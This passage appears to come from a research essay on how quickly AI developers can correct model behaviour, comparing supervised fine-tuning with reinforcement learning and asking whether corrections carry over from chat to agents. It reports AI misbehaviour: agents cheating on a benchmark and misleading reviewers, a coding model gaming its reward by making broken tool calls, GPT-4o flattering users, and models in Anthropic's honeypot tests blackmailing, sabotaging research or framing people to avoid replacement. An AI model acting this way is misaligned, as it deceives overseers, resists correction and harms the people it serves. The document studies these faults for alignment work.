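In the main experiments, a monitor found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. In ten it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer; some cases fell into more than one group. None of these attempts became a reported method. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a developer who relies on them needs a person or another model to watch for cheating.

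### What faster writing saves

Let *f* be the share of the cycle that writing takes up, and *s* the factor by which it speeds up. If the other stages take as long as before, then

new cycle / old cycle = (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*

If writing takes 60 per cent of the cycle and becomes ten times faster, the new cycle lasts 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 times as long as the old one. Instant writing would still leave 40 per cent of the original time. In the inequality *vT* < *r*, cutting *T* to 46 per cent of its original value lets uses drift about 2.2 times as fast before they move beyond the corrections.

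Sixty per cent is a high share. The first two rows of this table use the estimates for ten pharmacists writing 1,000 demonstrations as part of a five-month cycle.

| Case | Share spent writing | Cycle if writing is ten times faster | Cycle if writing is instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six to twelve minutes per answer | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| One hour per answer | 12% | 89% | 88% |
| Very few experts available | 60% | 46% | 40% |

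Machine writing can also lengthen other stages. Suppose that review takes 10 per cent of the original cycle in the last case, and that it takes twice as long with machine writing because reviewers trust the machine's answers less. The new cycle then lasts 56 per cent as long as the original, instead of 46 per cent.

The wait for a release may be longer than any of this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, or about one every ten weeks. A correction that just misses an update could wait that long, however quickly someone wrote it.

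Automating the experiments could save more time than automating the writing. For example, an agent that needs under two hours per attempt could much more quickly test dataset variants like the ones Anthropic tried against blackmail. If agents made 80 per cent of the cycle ten times faster, the whole cycle would take 28 per cent as long. Most of the remaining time would go on noticing the fault, deciding what the model should do and approving the release.

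### Faster channels

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without new demonstrations. The table applies three such methods to the model that invents colistin doses. The times for the first two come from OpenAI, and the time for the third comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor.

| Channel | Time | What it can correct | What it cannot correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit the system prompt | Hours | The model can decline, or use a list of doses in the prompt | The same fault wherever the instruction is missing or the model ignores it |
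| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day | The fault, if the latest update caused it | A fault that the earlier version shares |
| RL on live use | About five hours per update | Faults that make users react | A plausible wrong dose that nobody questions |

A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation. Editing it requires no training, and the prompt can supply knowledge as well as instructions. But prompting is often less effective than training. Zhang and colleagues compared SFT with an agent that put 20 chosen examples in the prompt. The prompted model still gave sycophantic answers in 35 per cent of cases, against 5.3 per cent after SFT. They used a small model, and larger ones may follow a prompt more reliably.

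OpenAI used the first two channels in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April and watched how people used it over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. Users had the old model back about five days after the release began, and OpenAI had spent roughly half of that time recognising the fault.

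OpenAI could have recognised the fault earlier. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated test results looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models has a whole section on not being sycophantic. The failure was therefore in evaluation, not in specifying the right behaviour.

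In an early assessment, OpenAI traced the fault mainly to changes in RL. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The system prompt may also have contributed. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain some of the flattery.

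The rollback also removed the update's intended improvements, such as fresher data, and could not make the model less sycophantic than the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced further work on training techniques and system prompts to reduce sycophancy further, and the fast channels reduced the harm while this slower work continued.

The third channel does change the parameters. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor updates its programming model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, trains the model on these and tests the new version before releasing it. The gains in live comparisons were modest. Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

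Faster updates also let new faults develop quickly. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its model, Composer, had made an invalid call to a software tool. Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. People had to diagnose both problems, so the five-hour cycle did not include the time it took to correct them.

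Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks will succeed less often in live use, because real users want their work done. A higher reward then means a better model, provided that the reward captures what users want. Their argument is more plausible for code, which either runs or doesn't, than for advice. Users who tried the flattering GPT-4o liked it, and a nurse given a plausible, confidently stated dose of colistin may well accept it and move on even if it is wrong, which live RL could count as a success.

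## Whether learned skills carry over to unseen tasks

However quickly new examples arrive, a developer needs fewer of them if each one improves the model's behaviour in more situations. Researchers first adopted instruction tuning because it improved performance on tasks outside the training data, so it would be odd to criticise it for failing to carry skills over to new tasks.

### The original case for instruction tuning

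In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Google researchers led by Jason Wei fine-tuned a language model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 language datasets, which they rewrote as instructions and grouped by type of task. To test the model, called FLAN, on one group, they fine-tuned it only on the others, so a model tested on translation had seen no translation task during fine-tuning. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

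Scores on unseen tasks rose as the researchers added task clusters to the training data. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, however, the same training lowered scores on unseen tasks, possibly because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

*Only-IF*, a 2024 paper by Zhang, Wang and Charton, examined the first condition more closely. They trained models to follow instructions for rewriting text strings, such as replacing one pattern of letters with another, then tested them on unseen instructions. The models could follow new instructions only if the training instructions came from a wide enough range of domains. Adding more variety within a few domains was not enough. On realistic datasets, a more varied mix of the same size also gave better results. By this standard, a thousand demonstrations about drug doses are a narrow dataset, even if they cover many drugs.

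### Evidence that SFT memorises

FLAN showed that supervised training can carry over to new tasks, but it did not compare SFT with RL. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) did so in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, whose title became a slogan. In one of their tests, a card game, the player has to combine four cards, using each once, to make a target number, usually 24. They changed the rules between training and testing. For example, if a jack counts as 10 in training, a jack, two fours and a six add up to 24. If a jack counts as 11 in the test, the same cards add up to 25, so the player needs a different combination, such as 4 × (11 − 6) + 4.

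The second test was navigation in an environment based on real places. Chu and colleagues varied the rules and the model's visual input. Models trained with RL coped with both kinds of change, especially when the reward depended only on the outcome, while models trained with SFT tended to memorise the training data and struggled with the variants. The researchers still found SFT necessary, because RL improved performance only once SFT had taught the model a stable output format.

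Later in 2025, Huan and colleagues reported a similar pattern for more realistic training in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics alone, using SFT in one case and RL in another. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results: models trained by RL on mathematics improved both at other kinds of reasoning and at tasks that need little reasoning, while models trained by SFT often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

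Both studies are fair evidence that SFT, as people commonly practise it, can transfer badly. Testing whether SFT itself is the cause requires changing the data or the length of training while still using SFT.

### Instructions that never changed

Lin and colleagues repeated the card-game experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for 15 epochs (passes over the data). The Sokoban data consisted of 3,981 one-box positions on a 6 × 6 grid, each paired with a correct move. The card-game data consisted of 10,000 demonstrations.

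In training, the prompt always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the tests, it gave them new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. Qwen solved 98 per cent of the puzzles with the familiar names and none with the new ones, which looks like memorisation.

Lin and colleagues then told the model to answer in numbers but scored it as though the old words were still correct. It succeeded 93 per cent of the time, so it could still solve the puzzle but had stopped following the instruction about how to answer. Early in training, both models had used the new names as instructed, but they stopped doing so as training went on. When every training prompt gives the same names, the loss does not reward a model for taking them from the prompt.

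To make the instruction matter, Lin and colleagues drew four random words for each Sokoban example and stated in the prompt which direction each word meant. They also tried chain of thought (CoT), in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table gives Qwen's success rates in per cent, with ranges covering three sets of new names.

| Training | Familiar prompts | Renamed moves | 10 × 10 grid, two boxes |
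| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 84–92 | 9 |
| SFT with chain of thought | 100 | 22–80 | 28 |
| SFT with chain of thought, varied prompts | 100 | 97–100 | 40 |
| RL after a little SFT | 90 | 55–76 | 10 |

Varied prompts solved the problem of new names but did not help with harder puzzles, where written reasoning helped. The results were similar in the card game. When face cards counted as 12, a number that never appeared in training, Llama succeeded 10 per cent of the time after SFT with varied prompts alone and 90 per cent when the demonstrations also contained reasoning.

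The explanation does not account for all the results. When Lin and colleagues ran the same test in the card game, Llama failed it but Qwen did not, so Qwen's weak results there must have another cause. And with five cards instead of four, Llama did better after RL (37 per cent) than after the best SFT (23 per cent).

The comparison with RL also favours SFT more than it appears to. In Sokoban, Lin and colleagues rewarded the model for choosing the same move as the expert, so their RL was also a form of imitation, whereas Chu and colleagues had seen the best transfer from rewarding outcomes. After RL, Llama solved only 43 per cent of the familiar Sokoban puzzles, so it was still poor at the game it was supposed to generalise from. Lin and colleagues also report no RL run with varied prompts, and they picked each model's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests.

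Still, the diagnosis is useful to anyone writing corrections. Suppose that every demonstration for the hospital's model begins with the same rule, "If the dose is not on the approved list, decline to answer". The model may learn to decline without using the rule. If so, changing "decline to answer" to "refer the user to the duty pharmacist" in the prompt will have no effect, and the developer will have to collect new demonstrations. If the demonstrations had contained many different rules, each with a response that obeyed it, editing the prompt might have been enough. The evidence for this comes from puzzles, so varying the rules is worth trying but not guaranteed to work.

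### A dip before the recovery

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. (This is not the Ren who wrote the thesis on learning dynamics.) They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, which had no post-training, on 20,480 mathematics problems. The larger Qwen3-32B had written the solutions with long chains of thought, and a program had removed those with wrong answers.

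After one epoch, the results were roughly the same as those of Huan and colleagues. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 77.8 to 90.5 per cent. Coding improved a little, from 37.5 to 42.2 per cent, but the share of instructions the model followed exactly fell from 64.2 to 54.3 per cent.

Then they trained the model for eight epochs and tested it along the way. The table shows averages over three runs, in per cent, except for the last column. The coding test is LiveCodeBench, and the science test is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions.

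| Training step | Coding | Science | Instructions followed | Tokens per coding answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 800 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 14,700 |
| 40 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 21,400 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 18,800 |
| 160 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 16,600 |
| 320 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 13,400 |
| 640 (eight epochs) | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 12,600 |

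Someone who tested this model at step 20 would conclude that training on mathematics had wrecked its coding. At step 640, the same person would conclude that mathematics teaches coding. In the run that Ren and colleagues use for most of their comparisons, coding reached 55.1 per cent and science 63.3 per cent. (They give the untrained model's science score as 44.1 per cent in one place and 41.8 in others, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

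The last column suggests that the model first learns to write at length and only later learns to use that length to make progress. In one geometry problem, the model at step 40 derived an equation it could not solve, repeatedly noted this, and ran out of space before answering. At step 640, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, but found and corrected it by checking the result with a second method.

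Developers can train a model for longer by repeating the examples they already have. Ren and colleagues compared about 2,500 examples repeated eight times with 20,000 examples seen once, for the same number of training steps. The small repeated set gave better results in coding (51.7 against 45.4 per cent) and in science (59.9 against 46.8). Seeing all 20,000 examples eight times was better still, though each training step then used eight times as many examples. Repetition is useful while writers are still producing new examples, because another pass over the data takes only computing time. It has a limit, however, and the model's scores fell on most tests, including mathematics, after 16 epochs at a high, constant learning rate.

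Some models recovered less fully than others. The coding score of IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base rose from 7.8 to 43.8 per cent, but the share of instructions it followed fell from 55.2 to 42.3 per cent and was still far below its starting point when training ended. InternLM2.5-20B-Base also ended slightly below its starting point on instruction following. Most users would consider an assistant less stable if it followed instructions less reliably, even if it coded better.

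### The quality of the solutions

Ren and colleagues also kept the model and the training schedule fixed and changed the data. All scores are for Qwen3-14B-Base, in per cent.

| Training data | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Instructions followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Solutions with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
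| Solutions written by people | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| A number game with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The human-written solutions came from NuminaMath, a public collection, and answered the same questions as the model-written ones. They were short, and some skipped steps. After training on them, the model was worse at everything in the table, even mathematics. Researchers who used only this dataset could reasonably have concluded that SFT does not generalise.

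According to Ren and colleagues, earlier studies of how well supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generalises commonly trained on NuminaMath, including the paper by Wu and colleagues that introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning. In that paper, plain SFT barely improved the mathematics model, and poor solutions in the training data may be part of the reason.

The most surprising result is in the last row, where the model was trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. The game contains no geometry, chemistry or programming, yet the model improved at all three kinds of test. Presumably it learned a way of working from the game's solutions, which show how to try something, notice that it fails and go back. In mathematics, training on the game even helped more than training on real mathematics problems whose solutions had no long reasoning.

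Skills learned from coding also carry over to other subjects, as those learned from mathematics do. When Ren and colleagues trained the model on coding problems with long reasoning, it scored 66.9 per cent in coding and 62.5 per cent in science, and its results on competition mathematics also rose steeply.

The model followed instructions more reliably after training on solutions without long reasoning. Training on solutions with long reasoning also weakened its refusals of harmful requests. A developer who cares more about a steady assistant than mathematical ability might therefore leave the long reasoning out.

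### Why weaker models gain less

The same 20,480 solutions did much less for smaller models. The 8-billion-parameter model's coding score rose only from 29.1 to 31.0 per cent, and its science score from 39.7 to 48.5. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's coding score fell from 9.1 to 7.0 per cent and its science score from 14.3 to 9.4, and it got slightly worse at mathematics itself.

The smallest model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, rose from 22.0 to 33.7 per cent, although Ren and colleagues say that it gained little or nothing on every test. Its coding result needs care because its answers averaged 28,900 tokens and the limit was 32,768, so many of them must have been cut off before the end. In one example, the model found the right candidates for a number puzzle early and then wrote dozens of times that it would check them.

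To see what the small model had failed to learn, Ren and colleagues compared how well the smallest and largest models predicted the words of the training solutions. The large model's advantage was greatest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", where the reasoning changes direction. The small model had learned how to do the calculations but not when to reconsider them.

What a model learns from examples seems to carry over to a new task when the model already has most of what that task requires. Size is only a rough guide to whether it does. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but is weaker at mathematics, and training on the number game raised its MATH500 score by less than one point. Similarly, in the 2021 FLAN study, instruction tuning helped on unseen tasks only above a certain model size. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning mainly selects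 among existing abilities. A result for a model of 7 billion parameters may therefore understate what the same examples would do for a stronger one.

### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Comparisons of SFT and RL usually give both methods the same questions. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the two methods can still learn from different numbers of answers. In their RL runs, the model wrote eight answers to each question and learned from all of them, whereas in SFT it learned from a single correct answer.

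Their RL method, GRPO, gives answer *i* the weight

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where *rᵢ* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer then gets a weight of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, so training makes the former more likely and the latter less. If all eight are wrong, none stands out and the question teaches nothing. RL therefore skips questions that are far too hard, while a developer using SFT may train the model to imitate answers it could never have found.

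Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other sets of questions, covering subjects such as planning, medicine and physical common sense. They took answers for SFT from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the model that had already been through RL. For the larger datasets, they matched the total number of answers that RL had used by adding 98,641 wrong answers to 39,623 correct ones.

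| Training | Number of answers | Average over the twelve tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | eight per question | 43.8 |
| SFT on the stronger model's answers | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on the stronger model's answers | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT on a mixture, 90% from the RL-trained model | 138,264 | 44.4 |

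SFT performed slightly worse than RL when they matched only the correct answers, but equally well once they included the wrong ones, possibly because a solution with a wrong result can still contain many good steps. Yu and colleagues similarly report in their survey that reasoning paraphrased by a model can be better training material than human solutions, even when it contains errors.

The claim that SFT "can even generalize better than RL" rests on the last row, but the evidence is weak, and it is safer to treat the two as equal. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so a lead of 0.6 could easily be chance, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

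The original gap may also reflect a smaller difference in reasoning than the averages suggest. After SFT on the 15,607 answers from the stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 0.8 per cent on a related exam. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, so guessing would give about 10 per cent. The model probably answered in a form the scoring program did not recognise, or never finished. Without those two exams, the averages become 44.7 for RL, 41.7 for SFT and 37.5 for the untrained model, and the gap shrinks by about two thirds. An unusable answer is still a failure for the user, but a developer can fix a formatting problem far more easily than an inability to reason.

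Hou and colleagues found that training on fewer distinct answers for more epochs, with about the same amount of computation, lowered performance on the other subjects. Ren and colleagues had found instead that repeating a small set was better than training on a large one once. Both may be right, because the experiments differ in many respects. Ren's examples were very long and came from another model, which makes them hard to learn in one pass. Hou's came largely from a model closely related to the one being trained, which may therefore have learned each example quickly and then benefited from new ones.

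Hou and colleagues think the extra answers helped by adding rare solution methods. They had a model label the methods in each answer and counted 138, from modular arithmetic to colouring arguments, most of them uncommon. They then trained a model without the answers that used the rarest methods. On MMLU-Pro, it reached correct answers by those methods 40 times, compared with 108 times for a model trained with those answers included. This shows that models use methods they have seen in training, but not how much of the overall improvement came from doing so.

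### Whether the objective or the data is to blame

The table brings the studies together. An arrow gives the score before and after training.

| Study | Model and training | New in the test | After SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAN | 137 billion parameters; over 60 language datasets | Types of task | Ahead of GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets | Not tested |
| Chu and colleagues | Card game and navigation | Rules and images | Struggled | Carried over |
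| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B; mathematics, few epochs | Other subjects and tasks | Often worse where little reasoning is needed | Better |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B; 3,981 Sokoban positions, 15 epochs | Names of the moves | 0% with fixed prompts; 97–100% with varied prompts and reasoning | 55–76% |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base; 20,480 mathematics solutions, 8 epochs | Coding | 37.5% → 55.1%; 20.4% with poor solutions | 44.0% |
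| Hou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B; 138,264 mathematics answers, 1 epoch | Twelve other tests | 33.8 → 43.7; 36.7 with another model's answers | 43.8 |

The dispute is over whether SFT transfers badly because its objective is to imitate given answers, or because of the data and training that usually go with it. A developer can keep SFT and improve the examples if the data is the problem. But if the problem is the objective, better examples can help only so much, and a developer who wants skills to carry over to a wide range of tasks should switch to RL.

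Three of the studies kept the training objective but changed the data or the length of training, and in each, most of the failure went away. So imitation does not by itself prevent transfer, even if its gradient puts extra weight on unlikely tokens. Lin and colleagues also tested whether SFT fails because it moves the model too far from its starting point. They added penalties for moving away from the original model, which helped with renamed moves, but less than varied prompts did.

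Defenders of RL have a good reply, which is that the better data came largely from models trained with RL. Hou's successful examples came mostly from such a model. With answers from the stronger outside model alone, SFT stayed at 36.7, even with 138,264 of them. Lin's demonstrations with reasoning came from a model that had first learned each game by RL. In both cases, SFT trained on behaviour first learned through RL. On this view, it makes little sense to credit the data and not the objective, because RL's advantage is that its objective produces suitable data during training, in the model's own style and with many attempts at every question.

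Hou and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the same side. In a much simplified model, each question has *K* valid methods, and the demonstrations mostly use one of them. They prove that RL ends up giving every method a probability of about 1/*K*. SFT reproduces the imbalance in the demonstrations. On test questions that only one method can solve, SFT does well if that method made up at least 1/log *K* of the demonstrations, but is right at most half the time if it made up 1/*K* or less. With 100 methods, those thresholds are roughly 22 per cent and 1 per cent, though the theorem strictly concerns very large *K*.

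The theorem makes RL look better than it is, however, because it assumes RL has access to the exact average reward over all possible answers. In practice, RL can reinforce a method only after the model has tried it. If the model uses a method 1 per cent of the time, eight attempts at a question will include it in only about 8 per cent of cases. Lin and colleagues ran into this problem and had to give their models a little SFT before RL, because the untrained models hardly ever earned a reward.

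Ren's results pose a greater challenge to the case for RL, because the solutions came from another model and the effects of training on them still carried over to coding and science. With the same questions and the same number of updates, RL reached 44.0 per cent in coding and 51.2 per cent in science, well below SFT. As Ren and colleagues say, this doesn't make SFT the better method in general. They did not match the computation used by the two methods, and SFT had a larger model to imitate while RL had only its own attempts to learn from. But the results do show that a developer can get wide transfer from supervised examples without first running RL on the model being trained.

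It is unclear why an outside model's answers worked so well for Ren and so poorly for Hou. Training length seems unlikely to be the main reason, since Hou's largest run processed 138,264 examples and Ren's 163,840, counting repeats. The weaker base model, the many wrong answers and the formatting trouble on two exams could each have contributed. None of these studies ran a more informative experiment, which would fine-tune a model on correct answers it produced before any RL, using the same number that RL uses. If SFT then matched RL, the data would explain nearly all of the gap between the two methods.

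On present evidence, the data and the length of training explain most of the failures in reasoning tasks, and RL's main advantage is that it generates good data without anyone planning for it. This view is not yet standard. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues still listed severe overfitting and limited generalisation among the intrinsic limitations of standard SFT. They cite Huan and colleagues for overfitting and Wu and colleagues for limited generalisation. Ren and colleagues questioned these same two studies over their short training and uneven solutions.

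These results leave critics of instruction tuning with a difficulty to point to, but it now lies in producing the right examples. Training on examples can improve a model on tasks about very different subjects, but the examples that did this had varied instructions, correct and detailed reasoning, or many different answers to the same question. A person writing demonstrations by hand would struggle to produce any of these in quantity. Here, models produced nearly all of them, and a program checked the results.

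The conclusions are limited because almost every test in these studies has an answer that a program can mark, unlike the decision to withhold a dose of colistin, and most of the training data passed a similar filter. The models are also open ones of modest size, mostly between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and none of Ren's exceeded 27 billion. Ren and Hou started from models with little or no training as assistants, so part of each improvement may come from learning to answer a question in the expected form. A commercial assistant can already do that, so a developer correcting it has less to gain from such examples and more existing behaviour to lose.

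## Whether corrected conduct carries over from chat to agents

A program can grade a puzzle more easily than it can grade good conduct, and the work people give to models keeps changing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers are giving models more tools and more freedom to act without a person's approval. This change clearly fits the third premise of the criticism, that uses keep moving away from the training examples.

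The best-documented case is Claude 4, whose safety training was almost all chat without tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat, but not for agents. Refusals can similarly fail when a request is in a language or format that differs from the training data.

### A test with nothing to refuse

The agent tests come from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in 2025. A fictional company gives the model a harmless business goal, access to its email and the ability to send messages on its own. The model learns that the company plans to replace it, or that the company's new direction conflicts with its goal. In the blackmail version, it also finds emails showing that the man due to shut it down is having an affair. Models from every developer tested acted harmfully in at least some cases, often after being explicitly told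 not to.

Kutasov and colleagues used three such tests, which they call honeypots because each offers a tempting way to do wrong. The model can blackmail someone in one, sabotage research in another, and frame someone for a crime in the third.

In the chat training, the harm was usually in the user's message, which asked for something dangerous or tried to trick the model into helping. The model could learn to recognise such messages and decline. In a honeypot, nobody asks for anything harmful, so a habit of declining harmful requests isn't triggered. The prescription queue poses the same difficulty for a model that has only learned to write "I don't know".

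In one transcript, the model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", then cited its goal and the high stakes as reasons to go ahead. It could already identify blackmail, so a correction only had to make it act on that information.

### Habits from the base model

Kutasov and colleagues think that a model reverts to the base model's behaviour when its safety training does not cover a situation. Emails about a threatened AI and a secret affair resemble the start of a thriller, and the AI behaves badly in many science-fiction stories, so a base model is likely to continue the text with the AI behaving badly.

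In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it used the name Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good conduct partly to a character named Claude. This doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, though, because the model still misbehaved quite often under its usual name.

A second test changed the base model's predictions about how AIs behave but kept the fine-tuning examples the same. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave well, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. It misbehaved significantly less in the honeypots than a model fine-tuned on the same chats without the fiction, although the stories were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios.

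Research from outside Anthropic also supports this. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI. They found that such text contributes to misbehaviour, and that adding documents about badly behaved AIs made the misbehaviour worse.

Kutasov and colleagues reject the rival explanations that the misconduct came from faulty safety rewards or from side effects of training for skills such as coding. One reason is that misconduct fell during a further round of RL, even in a model that had received none of their new data. Because that round used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, the result is decent evidence against faulty safety rewards but little evidence about whether training for skills caused the misconduct.

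### Ten thousand good examples with little effect

The obvious correction was to train on situations very similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, such as by sabotaging a competing AI. They collected responses and used a language model to filter out any in which the assistant chose the unethical option. This left about 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour, or 30 million tokens.

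SFT on these transcripts reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across the three honeypots only from 22 to 15 per cent.

Next, they kept the kind of scenario and the correct action but changed how the assistant explained itself by adding an instruction to the system prompt while collecting responses. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, operate openly within society's rules, argue against unjust rules and leave the final decision to people. They removed the instruction before training, so the model had to learn to respond that way without it.

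The new responses discussed the ethical stakes, whereas many of the old ones had ignored the chance to do wrong. SFT on the best set cut misconduct to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1 per cent. The number of examples does not explain the difference, because the pattern held when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set.

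Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons for an action matter more than the action. They mean the explanation a user can read, since they turned off the model's separate reasoning mode in these datasets. But the instruction may have changed other things about the responses, and they report no experiment that removed only the reasons.

The size of the training signal may also have mattered. The first set seems to have consisted of the model's ordinary responses. Sonnet 4 already behaved well in nearly four out of five cases, so it was already likely to produce many of those responses before training, and the gradient, *p* − *t*, is small for likely tokens. Responses written under a special instruction would have been less likely and given the model more to learn. Consistent with this explanation, training worked better when the researchers put an instruction to be ruthless before the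 well-behaved responses, which presumably made good behaviour less likely initially.

Either way, the result is more encouraging than Kang's experiment on self-correction, where models learned to write fluent checks that rarely fixed anything. A model may not have the ability to find a mistake in a calculation, but it can already decline to blackmail someone.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

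The most effective SFT data was what Kutasov and colleagues call the "difficult advice" dataset, which did not involve agents. In it, the user, rather than the assistant, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives advice.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid describes attacks that move faster than staff can approve countermeasures. Staff must authorise any measure that affects more than 10 per cent of the network, and he wants to know whether to raise that limit for automated responses. The assistant declines to choose a number, because operators, executives and perhaps regulators should make that decision. It asks what caused an earlier automated blackout and suggests ways to speed up approval.

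In a hospital version, a ward manager might ask whether staff could skip the pharmacist's second check to clear a backlog of prescriptions. The response would explain what the check prevents and how to clear the backlog faster without skipping it. The developer would then want to know whether the model still waits for the pharmacist when it clears the backlog itself.

In Anthropic's tests, corrected conduct carried over from chat to agents. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct in the three honeypots. All the training shown is SFT.

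| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, without the final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

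The advice worked as well as a set 28 times its size that resembled the test. The quality of the responses made most of the difference. Kutasov and colleagues built the dataset in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how the model should think and behave, into sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
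4. Have Claude review the message and rewrite it.
5. Generate a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole exchange with the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response.

Without step 4, misconduct was 2 per cent, within the margin of error. Without step 6, it was 19 per cent, hardly better than no training. The model that wrote the responses in step 5 had already been instructed to follow the constitution. A similar instruction had been enough to reduce misconduct to 3 per cent when the training scenarios resembled the test, so training examples less like the test seem to need better responses to have the same effect.

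The dataset is also closer to the test than it looks. Its design started from a summary of the fault, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests, and Claude listed the principles that seemed relevant. The test used a new setting and task but raised much the same moral question. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn conduct from advice and apply it as an agent, but not that training on good advice about unrelated subjects would have stopped the blackmail.

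### Suppressing a result or correcting a fault

Two of these datasets reduced misconduct to about 1 per cent, but the resulting models did not behave equally well. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the small and large sets of honeypot scenarios. Training close to the test had reduced misconduct there without a matching improvement elsewhere, so the correction was mostly local, in terms of the three grades.

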